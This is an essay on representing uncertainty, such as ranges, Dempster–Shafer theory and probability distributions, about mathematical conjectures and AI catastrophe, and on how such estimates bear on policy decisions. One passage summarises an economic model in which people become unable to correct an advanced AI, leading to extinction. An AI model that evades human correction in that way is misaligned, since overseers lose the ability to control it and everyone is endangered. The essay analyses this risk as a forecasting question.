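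In July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, proposes a simple test for whether a function built from polynomials can be reversed by another such function. In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems, according to Understanding AI.

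If AI systems keep settling problems at this rate, mathematicians could soon have the track record they lack. They would need to choose a list of open conjectures and write down their credences before anyone knew which ones the systems would solve. Some would stay open, and the solved ones might not be typical, which is also a problem with the 22 settled conjectures above. But after a few hundred results, a specialist who had often been 95% sure could at least tell whether she had been wrong closer to one time in twenty or one time in three.

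## Ranges and other replacements for a single number

To keep such a record, a mathematician has to write a probability beside each open conjecture. Her evidence may make her fairly sure that a conjecture is true without giving her any reason to write 95% rather than 92% or 98%. Many philosophers, economists and statisticians think this kind of uncertainty is real but a single number describes it badly.

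### Keynes, Knight and Ellsberg

The economist John Maynard Keynes took this position in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Like Franklin, he considered probability a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, but he doubted that it always has a numerical value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view that people can measure probabilities only in a very special type of case. In other cases, he thought, they can sometimes say that one conclusion is more probable than another but not by how much, and sometimes they can't say which is more probable.

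A mathematician may be unable to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is more or less probable than a human landing on Mars by 2050. This is different from thinking they are equally probable. Suppose she can't choose between a £100 prize if the hypothesis is true and a £100 prize if the landing happens. If she thought them equally probable, raising the first prize to £101 would make her choose it. If she still can't choose, she has no settled view of how the two probabilities compare.

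In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In his example of risk, a champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what proportion will, so he can treat the losses as an ordinary cost. AI existential risk is uncertainty in Knight's sense, because nobody knows what proportion of civilisations survive the invention of advanced AI.

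Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in 1961 that suggests people care about this distinction. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble at random, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
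| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they assign probabilities r, b and y to the three colours and want the best chance of winning, preferring I to II means that r > b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y > r + y, so b > r. No single set of probabilities satisfies both conditions.

This doesn't show the choices are reasonable. Some economists think people are misapplying a sensible habit of avoiding bets on unknown proportions, since a stranger who offers such a bet may have rigged it. Someone free to bet on either blue or yellow could remove the uncertainty by tossing a coin to choose the colour. The chance of winning would then be (b + y) ÷ 2, or exactly 1/3, the same as for red.

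### Sets of probabilities

A credence is imprecise if a range or set of probabilities represents it better than a single number does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise, coherent credences and updates them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The person whose beliefs the committee represents is committed only to what all the members agree on.

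In Ellsberg's case, red has probability 1/3 under every member of the set, while blue's probability ranges from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning compares 1/3 for bet I with 0 for bet II, and 1/3 for bet III with 2/3 for bet IV. She therefore chooses bets I and IV, a combination that no single assignment of probabilities could explain.

A set of probability functions contains more information than the ranges it produces. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 1% to 20% chance of killing everyone within ten years and a 3% to 35% chance within fifty. The ranges overlap, so they don't show which event she thinks is more probable. But every function in her set is coherent, so it gives the fifty-year event at least as high a probability as the ten-year one.

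A committee can also represent disagreement between real people, which averaging can distort. Suppose one expert gives each of two conjectures a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the conjectures are independent. Their probabilities that both conjectures are true are then 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But their average for each conjecture is 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 for both. Under the averaged probabilities, proving one conjecture would therefore support the other, though neither expert thinks it would.

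Lohn gives a simpler example of an imprecise credence. A die has a star on one face, two faces are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The die could have one to four stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. That range follows from what people have seen, but choosing a number within it requires an assumption. If the unseen faces have stars as often as the seen ones, the chance is 1/3. If each unseen face is equally likely to have a star or not, it is 5/12.

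### Lohn's alternative to p(doom)

In his brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn recommends a related method, Dempster–Shafer theory, which replaces a probability with two numbers. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a statement, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. For a star on the die, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6.

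In his courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable says that Colonel Mustard is the killer. This gives a Belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt, but it doesn't give a Belief of 0.2 in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can accuse a guilty man. With no other evidence, the Plausibility of his guilt is 1.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe happening. The answers give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A policymaker who would otherwise have heard "25%" might hear "25% for, 75% against, no ignorance" or "0.1% for, 0.3% against, 99.6% ignorance". Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so both reports correspond to 25%.

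He shows how this could change our view of a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project with concerned and sceptical forecasters, he takes the two groups' probabilities to be 25% and 0.1%. The groups could still agree about the evidence for catastrophe:

| Group | For catastrophe | Against catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
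| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

They would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the forecasters thought this, and their written arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

The 25% in the first row is a strange probability to report, because it comes from 0.2% of the available certainty and splitting the ignorance evenly would give almost 50%. Lohn's three numbers are useful because they show how little supports the 25%.

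The method is less convincing when Lohn combines experts' estimates. In his main example, one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, and the experts have independent evidence, Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. Neither expert then has evidence against catastrophe, so Plausibility is 100%.

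The remaining percentages could instead be certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The experts then agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also tries treating each expert as only 30% reliable, and a method called logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same evidence:

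| Meaning of the experts' remaining percentages | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 8% | 58% |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 8% | 59% |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5% | 75% |

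If the experts said only "15%" and "20%", a policymaker could receive any of these reports. Asking Lohn's extra questions would settle what the remaining percentages mean, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule.

A hidden starting point can also matter a lot. Dempster's rule gives 4% here, as Bayes' rule would if both experts had started at 50% and their separate evidence had lowered their credences to 15% and 20%. If they had started at 1% and their evidence had raised their credences to those levels, Bayes' rule would give about 81%.

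Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining answers can give strange and varied results. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He aims to improve communication, and his two questions could help with that even if nobody used the combination rules.

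### Where the end points come from

A range seems to replace one arbitrary number with two. If nothing in the evidence supports 10% over 12%, it is hard to see what could support a range of 3% to 30% over one of 2% to 35%. Using a set of possible ranges doesn't solve the problem, because the set would need boundaries too.

Sometimes the evidence does fix the end points, as with Lohn's die. Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance that someone builds dangerously capable AI this century and a 70% chance that governments fail to regulate it, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability of both is at most 60%, because it can't be higher than the probability of either one, and at least 30%, because the two probabilities add up to 130%. Multiplying them to get 42% would assume that they are independent. The range avoids this assumption, though it still relies on the 60% and the 70%.

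When nothing fixes the end points of a range, a defender can say that they are vague. A person may have no exact lower limit to her credence, just as there is no exact height at which people become tall. Lyon (2017) interprets imprecise credences this way. On this view, "3% to 30%" simplifies her opinion but can still describe it better than "10%" does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on practical grounds that a single probability is good enough for some purposes, a range is needed for others, and a set of ranges would seldom be worth the trouble. Similarly, we can ignore the moon when calculating a cannonball's path, but not when calculating the tides. The reply seems right, but it makes the choice of a range partly a matter of convenience.

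Ranges are also harder to score. The Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to state her real credence, but mathematicians have proved that no numerical score can do the same for every imprecise credence. For example, if a score only penalised ranges that missed the true answer, forecasters could always avoid the penalty by saying "0 to 100%". Researchers have proposed weaker requirements that a score for ranges could meet.

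### Ranges that never narrow

A very wide range may also stay wide whatever evidence arrives. Suppose someone has no idea whether a theory of AI is correct, so her committee includes every probability from 0 to 1. She then sees evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the theory is true. A member who started at x moves to:

1,000x ÷ (1,000x + 1 − x)

This is much higher than x for most members, but the member at 0 stays at 0. For any probability above 0, however small, there is also a member who started low enough to end up there. The committee therefore still covers the whole range. A slightly less extreme starting range has a very different result:

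| Range before the evidence | Range after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.001% to 99% | 1% to 99.999% |
| 1% to 99% | 91% to 99.999% |

The obvious reply is that nobody should start with the full range. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts completely ignorant stays completely ignorant, but noted that starting with an only slightly narrower range can lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022) also argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem.

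However, the table shows that the first objection then comes back. Lowering the bottom of the starting range from 1% to 0.001% hardly seems like a change of opinion, but it lowers the bottom of the final range from 91% to 1%. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for people who want credences to reflect only the evidence. Their credences can get stuck, and the apparent ways to prevent this seem to rely on something besides evidence. Another proposal is to remove members who gave the observed evidence an extremely low probability, but someone would have to choose the cutoff.

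Evidence can even make a range wider. The philosopher Roger White imagines a friend who knows whether some conjecture is true. She writes "true" and "false" on the two sides of a fair coin, with the correct answer on the heads side, and paints over the markings that show which side is heads. She tosses the coin and it lands with "true" facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the conjecture is true. For someone whose range for the conjecture is 0 to 1, seeing "true" widens their credence in heads from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0 to 1. Seeing "false" would have had the same effect.

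This result follows from her not knowing how to interpret the evidence, though it looks absurd because she seems to have learned nothing about the toss. A person who was 90% sure of the conjecture should now be 90% sure of heads, and a person who was 10% sure should be 10% sure, so every member of her committee is reasoning correctly.

### Turning down a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is tempting to say that the chance of the next object being toothpaste is something like 10% to 80%. Elga then offers two bets, one immediately after the other, to a person who knows about both in advance and cares only about money:

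| Bet | If the next object is toothpaste | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens. If her credence in toothpaste is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. Bet A is therefore worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4. A person with a precise credence always has a reason to accept at least one of them. But with a range of 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value for some members of the committee and a negative one for others. If she may refuse any bet that her committee disagrees about, she may refuse both and give up a certain $5. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational. (A Dutch book is a similar problem, but it involves a certain loss.)

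Elga considers several ways to prevent it. She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then the rest of the range wouldn't affect her bets. She could narrow her range whenever she acts, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. He objects that once she has refused bet A, refusing bet B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered bet A, so if she cares only about money, her earlier plan shouldn't matter.

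Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone following this rule can predict that if she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts bet A, she can predict that she will accept bet B too, because this turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. She therefore accepts both. But the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which is also hard to accept.

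Others reject Elga's standard. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that treating imprecise credences as vague ones avoids the problem. One can also accept that refusing both bets is a mistake but blame how the person chose rather than her range, which was a response to the stranger's odd collection of objects.

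Elga's argument would be of little help to an AI researcher even if it succeeded. He says that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence might be allowed to have different precise credences. The researcher would therefore need a precise credence, but the argument wouldn't determine whether it should be 2% or 40%.

### Probabilities of probabilities

Another way to express uncertainty about a probability is to assign probabilities to its possible values. This works well for a coin of unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the chance of a fourth head after three in a row is 4/5, while for a coin known to be fair it is still 1/2. The distribution describes uncertainty about a real property of the coin, its tendency to land heads, which further tosses can reveal.

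For a single event, the distribution reduces to its mean. If a researcher thinks two theories of AI are equally likely, and one implies a 1% chance of extinction and the other 19%, her credence in extinction is 10%. A colleague who is sure the chance is exactly 10% would make the same choices as she would between facing the risk from AI and facing a machine that kills everyone if it draws a black ball. A second toss of the coin would distinguish a distribution from its mean, but humanity can go extinct only once. The mean also can't explain Ellsberg's choices, because if every possible number of blue marbles is equally likely, the average probability of blue is 1/3, the same as for red.

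The distribution can still show how she would respond to new evidence. If she learned which theory was right, her credence would move to 1% or 19%, while her colleague's would stay at 10%. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrate this with three tennis matches. A spectator knows that the players in the first match are equally good, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better but not which one. She might give each player a 50% chance in every match, but she would learn far more about the likely winner from the opening games of the third match than from those of the first.

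A distribution is not a neutral way to say "I don't know", though. Suppose a forecaster can't guess the order of magnitude of a risk, so she gives equal weight to 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in 10 billion. The mean is about 1.1%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the first value. If she leaves out 1 in 10, the mean falls to about 0.12%. She has expressed her ignorance as a precise distribution whose mean depends mostly on the highest probability she chose to include.

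### Conjectures and catastrophes

A range doesn't remove the special difficulty with mathematical conjectures, because the rule that every theorem must get a probability of 1 applies to each probability function in the set that produces the range. A mathematician has to relax that rule before her range for a theorem can include anything below 1, and once she does, she can also have a single credence such as 0.99.

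A range could still describe her evidence better. She might put the chance that some hidden structure in the primes breaks Goldbach's conjecture between 0.1% and 3% and have no reason to be more exact. Giving the conjecture a 97% to 99.9% chance of being true would then be more candid than giving it 99%, though the difference would affect few of her decisions about what to work on.

With AI, the range would be much wider and would matter more. Carlsmith's estimates ran from about 1% to 40%, and people with different theories of AI have not found evidence that leads them to agree. A speaker who gives the whole range warns listeners that someone else could reasonably have picked another number. The speaker can also compare risks, since every probability in Carlsmith's range is more than 100 times the scientific estimate for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years.

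A range can mislead when the uncertainty is about what a statement means. Suppose a number theorist gives a probability of 70% to the Langlands conjectures as they stand today and 95% to versions with modest repairs. If she reports "70% to 95%", a listener will wrongly conclude that she is unsure what probability to give a single statement. An AI researcher who gives a range to cover several meanings of "doom" will be misunderstood in the same way.

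## What the numbers add to a decision

How exact a credence needs to be also depends on the decision it will be used for. Most decisions are between a few options, so many different credences lead to the same choice. A more exact credence is useful only if it could change that choice.

### Proof or counterexample

A mathematician working on an open conjecture has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Suppose a year spent looking for a proof has a 10% chance of success if the conjecture is true, and a year spent looking for a counterexample has a 10% chance if it is false. If her credence in the conjecture is 0.6, she has a 6% chance of success this year if she looks for a proof and a 4% chance if she looks for a counterexample. If her credence is 0.9, the chances are 9% and 1%. In both cases, she should start by looking for a proof.

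Her credence does affect how long she should keep trying. Each failed year multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by 0.9, because she had a 10% chance of proving it that year if it was true. If her initial credence is 0.6, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and fall below even after four failed years, whereas a credence of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, which take 21 years to fall below even.

If proofs are harder to find than counterexamples, the difference between a credence of 0.6 and 0.9 can change which one a mathematician should look for. Suppose she has a 2% chance per year of finding a proof if the conjecture is true, and an 8% chance per year of finding a counterexample if it is false. She should then look for a proof only if her credence in the conjecture is above 0.8. At 0.6, she would have a 1.2% chance of finding a proof and a 3.2% chance of finding a counterexample, but at 0.9 the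 chances would be 1.8% and 0.8%.

Gowers points out that for some problems, searching for a proof and searching for a counterexample are almost the same, because trying to build a counterexample and seeing why it fails is a good way to find a proof. Looking for a proof of a false statement can also be worthwhile. Early in his career, Gowers spent a long time trying to prove a theorem about Banach spaces, a type of abstract space. By the time someone found a counterexample, Gowers had already used ideas from the failed attempt to solve other problems.

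A field can make a poor choice if everyone acts separately on the same credence. Suppose 50 mathematicians are each 80% sure of a conjecture. Each looks for either a proof or a counterexample, and has an independent 10% chance of finding it if it exists. If all 50 look for a proof, there is about an 80% chance that someone settles the question. If 32 look for a proof and 18 for a counterexample, the chance is about 94%.

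The unit distance conjecture may have suffered from this problem. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that mathematicians had believed the conjecture, but the OpenAI model was told to prove or disprove it and tried to disprove it. The counterexample relies on ideas that, at least in retrospect, go back to earlier mathematicians, according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues.

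For many decisions, the chance of finding a proof matters more than the chance that the conjecture is true. Franklin's example is choosing a problem that a doctoral student can probably solve within about three years. A supervisor might be 99% sure of Goldbach's conjecture but give the student almost no chance of proving it. She might be only 70% sure of a minor conjecture but think the student has a 50% chance of proving it if it is true. The student would then have a 35% chance of proving the minor conjecture, so the supervisor would recommend it, and becoming surer of Goldbach's would not change her advice.

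### Codes that rest on an unproved statement

Much of internet security depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. Nobody has proved that this is difficult, and a proof that P does not equal NP would not show it. Gowers reports that mathematicians are much less sure that factoring is hard than they are that P does not equal NP. Known methods are far faster than trying every possible factor, and a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. In 2017 László Babai found a surprisingly fast method for another problem that, like factoring, is in NP but doesn't seem to be among the hardest problems in NP.

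A bank that uses such a code has to decide whether to replace it. Suppose that if a fast factoring method for ordinary computers exists, there is a 5% chance that criminals will find and use it in the next ten years. Suppose also that this would cost the bank £50 million. If the bank's credence that factoring is hard is 0.6, its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.05 × £50 million, or £1 million. If its credence is 0.9, its expected loss is £250,000.

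In either case, the bank should buy a safe replacement if it costs £100,000 and keep the old code if the replacement costs £5 million. Its credence affects the choice only if the price is between £250,000 and £1 million. The bank might also avoid the question by encrypting everything twice, with codes that rely on different unproved statements, so that criminals would have to break both.

### Thresholds for AI risk

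The same reasoning applies to measures against AI catastrophe. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, r the share of that risk the measure removes, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose L includes only the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today, valued at £1 million each, for a total of £8,000 trillion. The table applies the rule to three invented measures, using three estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from the 2022 tournament: the superforecasters' median (0.38%), the AI experts' median (3%) and the AI experts' upper quartile (12%).

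| Cost of the measure | Share of risk removed | Threshold for p | Worth it at 0.38%? | At 3%? | At 12%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | 1% | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| £40 trillion | 50% | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| £200 trillion | 50% | 5% | No | No | Yes |

The forecasters' disagreement doesn't affect whether to take the cheapest measure, since even the lowest estimate is 30 times the threshold for it. It does matter for the other two, the more expensive of which costs more than two years of the world's economic output. One of Hanania's readers claims that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, which is true for the cheapest measure but not for the most expensive one, whose threshold lies between those two figures.

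Arguments about p can distract people from r, which is at least as hard to estimate. If the cheapest measure removes 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, its threshold rises from 0.0125% to 1.25%, and the measure is no longer justified at the superforecasters' median. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which would make r negative. If they are right, a higher p is a stronger reason not to restrict it.

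The rule also requires p to be the risk without the measure, which may differ from the risk a forecaster expects. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers illustrates this with asteroids. If people were certain to divert any large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction from an impact would be about 0, but people would still need to prepare to divert one. The reader thinks AI may have no clear "without" case, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

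*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a more detailed model, in which a planner tries to make people as well off as possible over time. Advanced AI would increase economic growth to 30% a year but might cause extinction. In one version, people may be unable to correct the AI, which could lead to extinction 50 years later. The planner should develop it only if the probability that people can't correct it is below 1.2%. If forecasters' estimates of extinction risk are a rough guide to this probability, the planner should develop AI based on the superforecasters' median estimate, but not based on the experts'.

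In another calculation, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it were as low as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun estimates. The paper concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety. But in the model, this payment eliminates the risk entirely. If the best available measure removed only a tenth of the risk, the planner would pay much less for it. The calculation therefore shows how valuable safety would be but doesn't estimate how much more spending would reduce the risk.

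### Very large losses

The thresholds fall much further if L includes people not yet born. Suppose humanity's survival would allow another 10¹⁶ people to live, and each life is again worth £1 million. The threshold is then 1 in 10 billion for the £10 billion measure and 1 in 25 million for the £200 trillion measure. Every published estimate in the table is far above both thresholds, so the decision no longer depends on which forecasters are right.

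Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter when the possible disaster is large enough, someone could forbid almost anything by describing a large enough disaster.

The rule can also support opposite actions. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance that the £200 trillion measure would prevent people from developing a technology they later need to survive. If L counts only people alive today, this risk adds an expected loss of £800 million, negligible next to the measure's cost. If L includes the 10¹⁶ future people, it adds £1,000 trillion, five times the measure's cost. The decision then depends on comparing tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

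*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This reply works for anyone who accepts an estimate like 3%, because the two cheaper measures in the table are then worthwhile even if L excludes future people. But the chance that a particular action prevents the catastrophe may still be tiny. If a £1 million grant removes one part in 100 million of a 3% risk, it reduces the chance of extinction by 3 in 10 billion. Someone who distrusts tiny probabilities has as much reason to distrust this one.

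### Reasons that citizens could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor object to acting on these estimates because they think a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster must be able to explain it to the policymaker. This matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden and some people bear much more of it than others. In their example, a government would have to persuade people who benefit from openly released AI models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

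This is a good reason not to restrict anyone because of a number given without reasons. But the people exposed to the risk can also ask for reasons. If a company develops a system that might kill them, the belief that the risk is negligible is also a controversial one that reasonable people can reject. Carissa Véliz, who doubts forecasts of AI extinction, told The Irish Times that the people bearing most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared them to those who suffered from bankers' gambles before the 2008 financial crisis.

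Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. Whether that applies to AI depends on whether building powerful AI is more like publishing a book or like storing explosives near a school. Governments usually restrict such storage without requiring the school to prove that the explosives will go off. People need some idea of how dangerous AI is to decide which comparison is better.

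Narayanan and Kapoor also object that numbers create false precision. They describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call optimistic.

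In a response to their essay, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus argued that probabilities, unlike words such as "negligible", show where people disagree and make it possible to hold them to account. She imagined one person who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, and the probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another person puts them at 10% and 80%. After such an attack happens, the first person raises their probability of extinction to 1 in 1,000, while the second raises theirs only to 10.2%.

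The first person's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it happens imply at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the original estimate. If the original estimate was right, the attack could raise the chance of extinction to 1 in 10,000 at most. But the mistake supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that the attack would make them "more worried".

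She also described how a Metaculus forecast of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles gave conflicting opinions. The forecast was useful, and people could check it soon afterwards, when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. For AI extinction, people can check only forecasts of earlier events, and forecasters' accuracy on those has so far been almost unrelated to their views about extinction. Numbers therefore make it easier to find disagreements and mistakes than to find out who is right.

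### If the estimates are unreliable

Unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers agrees with them that the forecasts are unreliable, but asks how they can then be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

Scott Alexander makes a similar argument on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, against people who put the chance of dangerous AI at one in a million. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who claimed that level of certainty were wrong about 5% of the time. Alexander says that to justify such certainty, someone would need to be able to fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology and be wrong only once.

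He accepts that people can sometimes justify such confidence. They can say that a lottery ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning, because they know how the lottery works. But someone whose model of AI gives a one in a million risk also has to consider that the model may be wrong. If she is 95% sure of the model and thinks the risk is 2% otherwise, her overall estimate is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the model's.

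That would justify only the cheapest of the three measures in the table. The 2% is also a guess, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism leaves people unsure whether the risk is high or low, and that uncertainty is not a reason to treat the risk as 0.

### Predictions and power

Véliz makes a different objection in her book *Prophecy* (2026). Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy* quotes the book's claim that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe the world, as when an official pronounces two people married. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she says that many predictions are veiled commands. "It's going to rain tomorrow" can mean "take your umbrella." If a financial agency predicts trouble for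 a country, investors may leave and cause the trouble.

Harford retells a story from the book about King Louis XI of France, whose astrologer correctly predicted a death at court. Louis decided to have the astrologer killed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive.

Véliz says officials promoted statistics partly because they needed to justify their decisions to citizens and could no longer appeal to divine authority. She thinks technology companies now use predictions similarly, to avoid responsibility for their choices. She also told The Irish Times that panic over forecasts of extinction from AI increases the risk, because frightened people may hand over power to anyone who promises safety.

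These are reasons to ask who benefits from a forecast, but a forecast can be accurate even if someone benefits from it. If "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" is a veiled command to slow down, then "the risk is negligible" is one to carry on. A warning might also reduce the risk by making people more careful. Véliz's objection applies to mathematics only indirectly, since a confident prediction about Goldbach's conjecture can affect who gets a research grant, though not whether the conjecture is true.

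She advises people to prepare rather than predict, although she told McBrien that she encourages both and checks a weather forecast every day. People who prepare still have to choose which dangers to prepare for. Harford worries that AI forecasts draw attention away from nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics. To decide whether they draw away too much, people have to compare those risks with the risk from AI.

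### Does everyone act on a number?

Defenders of p(doom) sometimes claim that people who refuse to give a number are still acting on one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned NASA about the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

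NASA had to decide, but its decision did not necessarily reveal a probability. Suppose an official refuses to pay for the £10 billion measure in the table. If she accepts the table's other figures and wants to maximise expected value, she must think p is below 0.0125%. But she might instead think that p is 10% and that the measure would remove only 0.001% of the risk, which would raise the threshold to 12.5%. She might also believe that the government has no right to impose the measure, or she might never have considered it.

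Even if an official accepts all the other figures, her choices show only whether her p is above or below each threshold. If she pays for the £10 billion measure but rejects the £200 trillion one, she is acting as if p is between 0.0125% and 5%, a 400-fold range. Savage's method could narrow the range only with many more of her preferences, and no single set of probabilities fits choices like Ellsberg's.

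In mathematics, too, a researcher's choice of problem is weak evidence of the probability she assigns to a conjecture. In an online discussion of P versus NP, one participant suggested estimating the odds from researchers' careers, since many have staked theirs on P not equalling NP and hardly any serious researcher has done the opposite. But a researcher might choose a subject because it is interesting or likely to produce publishable results. Even if she considered only her chance of finding a proof, and either answer would be equally hard to prove if true, her decision to try to prove that P does not equal NP would show only that her credence in it was above 0.5.

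A more modest argument is that people already weigh likelihoods roughly when they decide, so writing the probabilities down should improve their thinking. The Violet Hour replies that this helps only if they already understand the possibilities well enough, which the confused poker player does not. Imitating one feature of an ideal reasoner doesn't always bring a person's decisions closer to ideal. For example, a person who tried to consider every hypothesis, as an ideal reasoner does, would never finish.

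Still, critics of the numbers can't avoid comparing probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think a 15% chance of catastrophe is a thousand times too high for an optimist, and Véliz writes that superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth. Neither judgement requires an exact p(doom).

### Deciding without agreeing on p

One alternative is to choose measures that are worthwhile for a wide range of probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be helpful even if the risk from AI were negligible. Protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks might be an example, because it would also stop ordinary criminals. If the protection costs £10 billion and prevents £12 billion in losses from ordinary crime, it is worth buying even if p is 0.

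However, such a policy may do far too little if p is high. If p is 12% and the policy removes 1% of the AI risk, a risk of 11.88% remains. As one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers points out, governments should also ask whether their policies would be good if the risk were high. Someone who rejects every measure that would be wasteful at a low p is in effect assuming that p is low.

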